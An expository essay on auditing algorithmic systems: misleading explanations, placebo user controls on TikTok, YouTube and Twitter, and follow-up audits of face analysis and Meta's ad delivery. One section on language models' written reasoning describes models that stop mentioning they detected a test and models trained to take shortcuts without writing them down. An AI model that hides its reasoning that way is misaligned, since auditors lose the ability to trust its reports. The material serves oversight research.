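A company may not need to lie to hide harm, since a true counterfactual explanation can leave out the role of the applicant's postcode. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that several explanations often fit the same decision, and whoever supplies them can choose the most flattering. That choice deprives a refused applicant of grounds for a complaint.

### Why one person cannot detect a false explanation

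*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that explains its decisions over the internet to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of skin colour but blames the person's white shoes. The person can confirm that the shoes are white, but cannot see whether the bouncer applies the same rule to everyone else.

A company can do this systematically. It first makes its decision using a forbidden trait, such as age. It then finds a second rule that ignores age but gives the same answer for this person, and explains that rule instead. Such a rule always exists, because every yes-or-no rule that ignores age has an opposite, so exactly half of all possible rules of this kind give the answer the company needs for any applicant. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore prove that nobody can detect the deception from a single explanation.

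Two people who compare their decisions and explanations have a better chance of spotting a false explanation. If a bouncer turns one person away for wearing white shoes but admits another who is also wearing them, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan look for pairs of people who match on every permitted trait but get different decisions. They prove that at least one such pair exists whenever a system uses a forbidden trait, but someone still has to find it.

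To see how hard that would be, they trained 30 neural networks on the German loan data. They then replaced applicants' values for four traits with other people's: employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex combined with marital status. Replacing all four changed 4.25 percent of decisions, while replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27 percent.

If a share q of pairs reveals a conflict, the chance that n pairs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, a tester needs about 106 pairs when all four traits change and about 1,700 when only sex and marital status do. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99 percent confidence, but with its own rates those figures correspond to 99.9 percent.)

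A refused applicant is unlikely to submit a hundred fake applications, and a lender could block anyone who tried. A hundred is a small number for an auditor who can send requests automatically. The proof is therefore a stronger objection to relying on individual explanations than to auditing. A right to an explanation would do more to expose discrimination if somebody collected the explanations and compared them.

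### Defences against false explanations

Some researchers are trying to repair the explanation methods themselves. *SHLIME* (2025), for instance, is a proposal to make LIME and SHAP harder to fool.

*ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptography instead. The company first makes a "commitment", which binds it to one model without revealing that model. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed model and computed the explanation correctly. The proof convinces the recipient of this without disclosing anything else. The paper adapts LIME to make such proofs practical and shows that the scheme is feasible for neural networks and for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

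This would stop a company from inventing a new rule for each applicant, but by itself it would not stop the disguise that Slack and colleagues built. Their disguised model is a single model, so a company could commit to it and then truthfully prove that it had computed LIME's misleading explanation correctly. An auditor would still need to test the model on realistic cases.

The law has also become stricter since 2019, when the *Fairwashing* paper warned that dishonest companies could exploit the lack of a legal definition of a valid explanation. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's highest court required companies to describe the procedure they actually applied, so a lender that explained a rule it had not used would probably break the GDPR. Enforcement is less certain. Verma and colleagues note that the EU AI Act treats explainability as essential but does not specify techniques or enforcement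 mechanisms for achieving it in audits.

### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

Explanations can also be wrong without any sign that someone designed them to mislead. TikTok gives users reasons for the videos in their feeds. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) checked these reasons with sock puppet accounts. The method suits the question because the researchers knew everything their accounts had done.

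Some of the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos were generic and always appeared, such as "This video is popular in your country". Many others did not match what the accounts had done. One account had never commented, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to that account.

The audit does not establish why this happened. TikTok may produce its explanations separately from its recommendations, using stock phrases that only loosely fit. A real user who never comments could notice this mistake, but someone who comments often would find the same reason believable, even if comments had played no part in the choice of video. No ordinary user can check whether a video's popularity in their country was the real reason.

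*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* notes that this audit took place before the Digital Services Act, which may have changed how platforms behave. The 34 percent figure may therefore be out of date, but the method would work just as well today.

### Do true explanations help reviewers?

Even if a company is honest and its explanations are accurate, the people who review its system's decisions must be able to use those explanations. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 600 people recruited online.

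Each participant read 14 short biographies and judged whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. The system was wrong six times, always in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

The researchers divided participants at random into three groups. The first saw only the recommendations. The second also saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "wife". The highlights came from two simple models, each of which actually used the kind of words it highlighted. Both models gave the same 14 recommendations, so the second and third groups differed only in the explanations they saw.

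Participants without explanations were right 59.5 percent of the time. Those who saw job-related words scored 56.9 percent and those who saw gendered words scored 58.0 percent, but chance could easily account for the differences. Even with accurate explanations, people did about as well as they would have by accepting every recommendation (57.1 percent).

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the system's fairness at 2.5 on average, compared with 3.5 for those who saw job-related words highlighted. They also overrode the system more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. But they overrode both correct and wrong recommendations, and the balance between the two did not improve.

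These extra overrides still made the results more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3 percent of the women professors for teachers and 21.9 percent of the men, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights, the gap fell to 9.7 points because participants wrongly classed fewer women and more men as teachers. Job-related highlights made the gap wider than it was without explanations.

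An employer that looked only at the gap might conclude that the gendered explanations had helped people find the system's mistakes, when they had only spread the mistakes more evenly. The job-related highlights are more worrying for oversight because they accurately described a model whose errors followed stereotypes, yet made reviewers more likely to leave those errors in place. A company that wanted to discourage overrides could choose a model that reached the same results using words that seem relevant to the job.

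The participants were ordinary internet users, and the researchers had left out biographies that were too easy to classify. Experienced recruiters might do better. But the result is consistent with *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations based on the importance of each input rarely help people and AI together do better than either alone. Many studies have found that explanations made people worse at judging when to rely on AI.

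Some studies report that people make better decisions when they are given explanations. Schoeffer and colleagues cite one in which explanations greatly improved people's accuracy at detecting deception. But if an AI system is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it better. To rule this out, an experiment has to count separately how often people reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

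### Finding a fault nobody suspects

The reviewers in that experiment judged one case at a time. Auditors and engineers more often have to decide whether a whole model is fit for use, and they may not know what could be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is a model that seems to detect arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a tag that the hospital adds to some of the images.

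The researchers planted faults of this kind in models for dog photographs and X-rays. Each faulty model relied on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A model counted as faulty if adding the signal to other images made the model switch to the associated answer more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Some participants received a warning about possible false signals and others did not. The study compared three kinds of explanation with none at all:

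- A heat map marks the parts of an image that most affected the answer.
- A ranking of training images lists the examples that most influenced the model.
- A concept test measures how far the answer depends on an idea that a person has named, such as stripes.

The table gives the median recommendation in each group, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
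|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Heat maps and concept tests lowered its rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the people who had the concept test rejected the model. This is the least surprising result, because someone has to suspect a concept before testing for it.

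Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations without human judges. Heat maps could pick out a visible tag in an image. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it, so an auditor who trusted them might wrongly conclude that a sound model was flawed. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed a model's dependence on background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

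Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute part of this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They criticise the measures used in such comparisons and argue that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults. If they are right, software that compares explanations from many models might catch what people miss, though that would not change what the 200 participants did.

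### When explanations did help

Explanations did help people notice unfairness in an earlier experiment. *Explaining Models* (2019) compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of a whole model. Explanations of single decisions were better at exposing unfair differences between cases. "Sensitivity-based" explanations, which describe how changing a particular trait would affect the result, were the most effective at revealing that trait's unfair effect.

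This is close to a counterfactual that names the forbidden trait. The reader learns directly that the trait mattered, whereas a reader of highlighted words has to work out what they imply. The task was also easier in one respect, because participants judged whether the system was fair, not which answers were wrong. Schoeffer's participants similarly saw gendered words as unfair quite readily, but this did not help them find the errors.

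Even the sensitivity-based explanations worked only for people who already thought using the trait was unfair. People who trusted machine learning to be fair became more confident in its fairness when they saw an explanation of the whole model. A regulator could reduce this dependence on personal opinion by telling reviewers in advance which traits a system must not use.

In both *Explaining Models* and Adebayo's study, the explanations that helped addressed a specific suspicion about a named trait or concept. Explanations therefore look more useful for confirming a suspected harm than for discovering an unknown one. An auditor could get the suspicion from users' complaints or a paired test, then use explanations to look for the cause.

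### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read this text as an explanation. METR's investigators used such reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Unlike LIME's output, the text comes from the model while it works on the task, so it can reveal a plan that no auditor had thought to test for. But it may not mention everything that affected the answer.

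The newer models in Transluce's experiment no longer wrote that they had recognised an employee of an AI company. An auditor cannot tell from the text alone whether the models have stopped recognising such people or only stopped writing about it.

Training could cause this kind of gap by accident. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

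An auditor who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would report an improvement in either case. Auditors who rely on written reasoning should therefore ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or punished its content. They should also compare the reasoning with what the model did, as Mousavi and colleagues compared TikTok's reasons with how their accounts had behaved.

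Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, are looking for explanations that do not depend on what a model writes. Some of their tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In principle, such a tool could show that a model had detected a test even if its written reasoning never mentioned one.

A fluent translation can be wrong, so auditors need to check translations against cases with known answers. Models with deliberately planted faults, like those in the hidden-objective experiment, can provide such cases. But good results on planted faults may not carry over to other faults, just as the lie-detecting probe that Goyal and colleagues tested did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Outside auditors also cannot run these tools on a closed model without access to its internals, so they would usually have to rely on the company's own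 readings.

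## Whether user controls do what they say

A control setting can mislead people just as an explanation can. In a lawsuit, New York alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children and teenagers, safety tools that did not work. One was "Algo Refresh", which is meant to reset recommendations for people who want to get away from unwanted or harmful videos (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). The allegations became public on October 7, 2026. TikTok disputes them, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026), which says the alleged experiments measured engagement and advertising revenue.

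If the allegations are true, these tools were placebo controls. Other controls have some effect, but less than their labels suggest, or only for a while. An auditor therefore has to find out whether a control changes what the system does, whether the change lasts, and whether users can tell if the control works. If users could easily tell, they could report broken controls themselves and auditors would have less to do.

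### A slider that shuffled the feed

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied how people react to a control whose effect is hard to check. They showed people a Twitter feed with a "popularity" slider, which in some cases shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with no slider.

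Participants easily found reasons to think that posts matched the slider's setting when they did not. When the feed was not what they expected, they often blamed themselves, whether the slider was real or random. This weakens the argument that auditors can use users' complaints to decide where to look, because people who blame themselves for a broken control are unlikely to complain about it.

The study also covered how people managed their own social media feeds. Using the platforms' real settings made little difference to their satisfaction, and many relied on tricks such as scrolling quickly past posts they did not want.

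### A larger test and a smaller effect

Companies have a strong reason to offer a slider that does nothing if it makes people much happier. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested the effect again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), with 762 adults from a panel that samples households across the United States.

They considered four reasons why a random slider might please people:

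- People expect the slider to improve the feed, so they see an improvement after using it.
- People have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction, whatever the click does.
- People like having a control available, even if they never use it.
- A shuffled feed is more varied than one in date order, so the slider really does improve it.

Each participant browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds under one of five conditions. The working slider had seven positions, each showing the posts in one band of popularity, measured by likes. The placebo slider shuffled the feed and divided it into seven parts. Both sliders started switched off, so people who ignored them saw the same date order as people with no setting. A third control, the swap button, only swapped the first two posts, to test whether clicking alone was enough.

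| Condition | Participants | Used the control |
|---|---|---|
| No control, date order | 66 | – |
| No control, random order | 66 | – |
| Working slider | 254 | 80 (32%) |
| Placebo slider | 226 | 64 (28%) |
| Swap button | 150 | 43 (29%) |

Satisfaction was similar in all five conditions. The largest difference, between the working slider and the random feed with no control, was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Under the researchers' model, there was a 96 percent probability that this difference was below 0.45 points. The placebo slider's average effect was even smaller.

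Only about 30 percent of the people who had a slider used it, which reduces the average gain. But low use cannot explain the whole difference from the 2018 result. Even if all the 0.13 points came from the 32 percent who used the working slider, their average gain would be 0.13 / 0.32, or about 0.4 points, less than half of what the earlier study found. The researchers also ran follow-up experiments and analysed 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds. More than 60 percent of those with a slider used it, yet average satisfaction was about the same with the working slider as with no control.

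The 2018 slider may have been useful even when it was random. Participants in that study saw only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider let them see others, whereas participants in the later study could keep scrolling. Hsu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, part of the original effect was not a placebo effect.

Expectations are the best supported of the four reasons. The estimated probability of feeling in control was 12 percent for people who used the placebo slider and 8 percent for those who didn't, and people who felt in control were more satisfied. But participants chose whether to use the slider. The analysis adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, such as how far people generally feel in charge of their lives, but may have missed others.

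Research outside social media also suggests that a meaningless choice has little effect. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, some of whom chose between identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds. Having a choice rarely made them feel more likely to get the result they wanted.

The claim that fake controls satisfy people is therefore much weaker than it seemed in 2018, at least for a slider on a feed. The placebo effect on satisfaction was small, but in the main experiment, using the placebo slider increased people's feeling of control about as much as using the working one did. An auditor could not have told the two apart by asking users whether they felt in control.

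The tests also lasted only a minute and used a slider that changed the feed immediately, while many real settings take effect slowly or out of the user's sight. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a Facebook setting that was supposed to limit data sharing to friends. Facebook still shared the data with outside apps that those friends used, which nobody could have discovered by looking at a feed. The resulting lawsuit ended in a $5 billion settlement.

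### YouTube's buttons

Researchers can at least measure whether a feed's controls change what people see. *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), an early large test by Mozilla, drew on 22,722 volunteers, about 568 million videos and a survey of 2,758 people.

Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. Clicking it pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, which the researchers had assigned to each volunteer at random. They counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had already rejected. YouTube's most effective button prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11 percent.

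*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports very different results from a test with sock puppet accounts in August 2022. Each of the 139 accounts watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the US political left or the US political right. It then tried to remove the topic by using one method 40 times. On average, the "Not interested" button removed 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage.

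| YouTube control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: reduction in topic on homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on the video disliked |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two studies measured different things. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they disliked and otherwise used YouTube as usual, so they may have kept watching similar videos. The sock puppets repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else. "Not interested" may therefore work well for someone who uses it persistently and poorly for someone who clicks it occasionally. The figures from Liu and colleagues are also less precise than they appear, because each combination of method and topic rests on only about 50 recommendations.

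The studies also differ on which button works best. In the sock puppet study, "Don't recommend channel" almost eliminated the channels an account had blocked, but other channels on the same topic still made up 16 to 24 percent of the homepage. That button would do better in Mozilla's study if many of the similar videos came from the channel the volunteer had rejected.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 Americans. Many had never heard of the most effective button, but people who had used the buttons ranked them in nearly the same order as in Mozilla's experiment. With only four buttons, this could be a coincidence, but it may also mean that people who use a control for months learn something about how well it works, which nobody could do in a one-minute test.

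A control can also work on one part of a platform and fail on another. None of the methods significantly reduced how often the topic appeared in the list that YouTube shows beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues suggest that this list depends mainly on the video itself. That design is reasonable, but someone who clicks "Not interested" on the homepage would not know that it has so little effect on the list.

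Neither study measured precisely how long the effects last. Mozilla shows the recommendations of one person who removed a medical horror story from their watch history in December 2021 and was still getting similar videos three months later. Liu and colleagues checked the homepage only once after their accounts had finished clicking.

### TikTok's "Not Interested" button

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both the immediate effect of a control and what happened later. Earlier audits had mostly used TikTok's website, but about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, so the researchers ran the mobile app on simulated phones.

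Their main innovation was to copy accounts. They recorded the data that an account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then sent equivalent data from new accounts that had watched nothing. To test this, they made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos. TikTok showed all four about as much cooking content as it showed the original, and far more than it showed new accounts. The researchers could therefore give several accounts the same history and vary only what each did next.

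The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Each run had three phases of 200 videos.

In the first phase, an account searched for one topic (cooking, betting or fitness), watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting each made up 44.5 percent of the 200 videos in their respective feeds, and fitness made up 38 percent. In the feed of an account that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5 percent and the other two topics 1.5 percent each.

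In the second phase, the researchers made four copies of the account. On two, they skipped every video within two seconds. On the other two, they watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested", an option that TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press.

The researchers compared the two methods with a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

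Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of videos on the topic under each method, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of videos, and p is the share when both methods are combined. A z above 2.58 is significant at the 1 percent level. In a preliminary test with cooking, the topic made up 64 of 400 videos (16 percent) for accounts that skipped and 19 of 400 (4.75 percent) for accounts that used the button, so z is about 5.2. The share was 30.5 percent for accounts that kept watching, so skipping also reduced it, but the button brought the feed close to that of an account with no history.

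In the third phase, one account from each pair kept objecting, while the other stopped objecting and watched videos on the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if the second account was then shown significantly more videos on the topic.

| Topic | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
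| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Not Interested" does work as a control. It usually worked better than skipping, and in the remaining runs the two methods did not differ significantly. The experiment may understate its effect, because the accounts watched each unwanted video before rejecting it, and TikTok treats watching as a sign of interest.

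The button also gave some protection against a relapse, which happened in 5 of 15 runs after "Not Interested" and in 11 of 15 after skipping. But the topic may have returned in the other runs too, because only a large difference between the paired accounts counted as a relapse. If the account that kept objecting saw 10 videos on the topic, its twin had to see at least 25.

The accounts that relapsed stopped using the button and started watching videos on the topic at the same time, so the study cannot show whether the button's effect would also fade for someone who stopped using it but kept avoiding the topic. The study also used only accounts that had a single interest and never liked a video or followed anyone. Kaplan and colleagues say their findings do not contradict users who found the button useless, since a change can be statistically significant and still fall short of what people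 expect.

### When a control breaks its promise

Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the study, thinks a button like this could put TikTok in breach of the EU's Digital Services Act. In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, he argues that a company has to make a button work as labeled, and that one that doesn't is a "dark pattern", a design that deceives or manipulates users. TikTok had not responded to the university's news site by the time of publication.

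Article 25 of the Act covers interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act's preamble says that such practices can do this "either on purpose or in effect". On that reading, a regulator would not have to prove that TikTok meant the button to fail. The European Commission has already fined X under the Act, partly because it found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

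TikTok presents its button as a way for people to tell the algorithm that they no longer want to see certain content, but it is hard to decide exactly what TikTok is promising. It could mean "never again", "less for now" or "until I watch it again", and the audit's results look worse under the first reading than under the last.

A Dutch case dealt with a simpler version of the problem. Facebook and Instagram let people choose a feed without profiling, as Article 38 requires, but switched back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled against the company on October 2, 2025 (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The court reasoned that people who move around an app are not deliberately undoing their choice, and that making them choose repeatedly leads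 to "choice fatigue". It ordered Meta to keep the choice until the user changes it.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta had stopped contesting the breach in that appeal, but it still disagrees with the finding and plans to challenge it in full proceedings. The order is provisional and protects only Dutch users. In May 2026, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

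This reasoning would only partly support Sapiezynski's argument. Meta discarded choices that people had done nothing to withdraw, while TikTok brought a topic back after an account had watched it again. TikTok could say that watching is a new choice, but an explicit request should arguably count for more, since someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment. TikTok could avoid the dispute by stating how long a request lasts, or by asking users before it brings a rejected topic back. Fabbri notes that the Commission has not yet officially interpreted what the Act requires of such controls.

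### How to audit a control

Since users cannot reliably tell whether a control works, auditors have to test it. They first need a precise statement of what it should do, including where it applies and for how long. They can then compare accounts with the same history, some using the control and some not, both immediately and after several months.

An audit of a user control needs to include accounts that do not use it. In the YouTube study, the share of an account's topic grew by an average of 32 percent when the account only refreshed the homepage. If an auditor compared an account only with its own past, a control that kept a topic's share at the same level would seem to do nothing, although it had prevented that growth.

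Few user controls have been tested to see whether they work as labeled. In April 2025, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reported that there were no audits of Instagram or YouTube Shorts. Auditors would have to repeat each test, because a company can change what a control does without changing its label.

A platform can sometimes be justified in ignoring what a user asks for through a control. Hsu and colleagues imagine a platform that quietly ignores requests for more dieting videos from a person with an eating disorder, who keeps asking for them, in order to protect their health. An auditor could accept such an exception more easily if the platform had written it down beforehand.

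A placebo experiment like the one New York alleges would be much harder to find from outside, because most users would have a working control. Suppose a company gives a broken version to one user in a hundred. An auditor with five test accounts would have a 95 percent chance (0.99⁵) of getting only working versions. The auditor would need about 230 accounts for a 90 percent chance of getting at least one broken version, and might then mistake it for a technical error.

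The company's own records would show which users had the broken version of the control. Comparing them with users who had the working version, as a drug trial compares a placebo with the real drug, could provide the best evidence of how well the control works. An auditor with access to internal documents should therefore ask for the results of every experiment the company has run on its controls.

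## Whether audit findings lead to change

An audit can show that a control does not work or that a model is biased, but somebody still has to fix the problem. To find out whether anyone did, researchers have to repeat the test later. The best-known example concerns facial analysis software.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (the maker of Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 80 percent of one common set of test photographs and 86 percent of another, so a good average score could hide many errors on everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament. The services misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned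 men.

Buolamwini and Gebru announced their results much as security researchers announce a software flaw, giving the companies time to respond before naming them. They sent the three companies a version of the paper without company names in December 2017 and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its service after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. It used the same photographs, which none of the companies had received. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each service's highest and lowest error rates across the groups. Darker-skinned women always had the highest error rate.

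| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

The three named companies also reduced their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they became fairer without losing accuracy.

Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group because nobody had tested them in 2017. They may have improved as fast as IBM and Microsoft from a worse start. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that it caused the repairs.

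The follow-up also found that IBM had made less progress than it reported. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 percent.

The repairs covered only the task that the audit had tested. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM created a new problem when it looked for more varied photographs, because it took them from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

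### Facebook's adverts

More accurate software is also easier to sell, so the face-analysis companies had a commercial reason to act. Fixing the problem with Facebook's adverts was more likely to cost somebody money.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes later complaints by women and non-binary job seekers about adverts for work such as roofing and driving. Their lawyer said it was hard to find people who could complain: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

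Facebook agreed to change its advertising tools in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. But researchers found that bias could also arise after an advertiser had chosen an audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) credits Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues with the method that first showed this. Ali's team ran pairs of adverts with neutral targeting and found that Facebook's algorithm delivered them unevenly by gender and race. Sapiezynski and other researchers later found that bias persisted in the tools covered by the settlement.

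*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) explains how adverts can reach groups unequally without any intention to discriminate. A platform's predictions of who will respond to an advert may follow stereotypes. Some groups also cost more to reach because other advertisers are competing for them. In one study, women were more expensive to reach than men, so adverts for science and technology jobs went mostly to men, although the advertiser wanted to reach both equally.

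The US Justice Department concluded that skewed delivery broke the Fair Housing Act and sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" for housing adverts. For each advert, the system compares two figures for every group:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advert views on Meta, over the past 30 days, by people whom this advert could reach.
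- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular advert.

The variance adds up the differences and halves the total:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

For example, if men and women each account for half of the eligible views but men receive 40 percent of an advert's views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 percent, which means a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. The system then raises or lowers Meta's bids for later views to bring the ratios closer together. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7 percent must have a variance of at most 10 percent by gender, and 81 percent must meet the same limit by estimated race.

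### Testing the remedy

The consultancy Guidehouse checks every four months whether Meta has met these targets. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies, but it cannot inspect Meta's internal data and runs no adverts of its own. It can therefore catch an error in Meta's arithmetic more easily than an error in the data.

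Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as a housing advert, which turns the system on, and once without the label. Because Meta requires the label on real housing adverts, they used adverts for other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They chose the audiences from North Carolina's voter records and ran 36 pairs.

Half of the pairs measured variance by race. In all 18 of these, variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it, including 15 where it was below 5 percent with the system. Variance by gender was mostly below 5 percent even without the system.

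The researchers could not see Meta's true eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging across the adverts that had run with the system on. This may make the system look somewhat more accurate than it is, but the results show that the system gave very different adverts similar audiences.

With the system on, adverts reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost the advertiser 12 percent more. In four of six tests with the hair product advert, both groups being compared saw less of it. A housing advert could become fairer in the same way without any more Black families seeing it. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an advertiser's budget into separate campaigns for different groups reached more people in every group, for less money, than Meta's system did.

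They also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The targets count views, not people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. Every advert also counts equally, whatever its size. The researchers used a sample of about 33,000 political adverts as a stand-in to calculate the effect. If Meta exempted the largest 19 percent, which the target for race allows, the remedy would not cover 79 percent of all views. They did not find that Meta was doing this.

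The settlement covers only housing, but Meta said it had voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit. To check this, Imana and colleagues ran the hair product advert under each label. They estimated that Black users made up about 42 percent of the eligible audience.

| Label on the advert | Share delivered to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
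| Housing | 43–44% |

This part of the study used one advert and three audiences, so the exact figures may not hold for other adverts. Still, the company and the advert were the same throughout, and Meta had to meet legal targets only for housing.

Corpus and Koenecke, writing in 2026, describe Meta's system as still in use. Google's advertising service has no equivalent. They worked with a state agency that wanted its Google adverts for small business support to reach men and women equally, but the adverts reached men disproportionately. The agency had to correct this itself by splitting its budget. As with face analysis, repairs at the companies that auditors named did not extend to the rest of the industry.

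### A required audit with no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers in the city that rely heavily on an automated tool to hire or promote people have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. They must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40 percent of white men and 28 percent of Black women, and no group has a higher rate than white men, the ratio for Black women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

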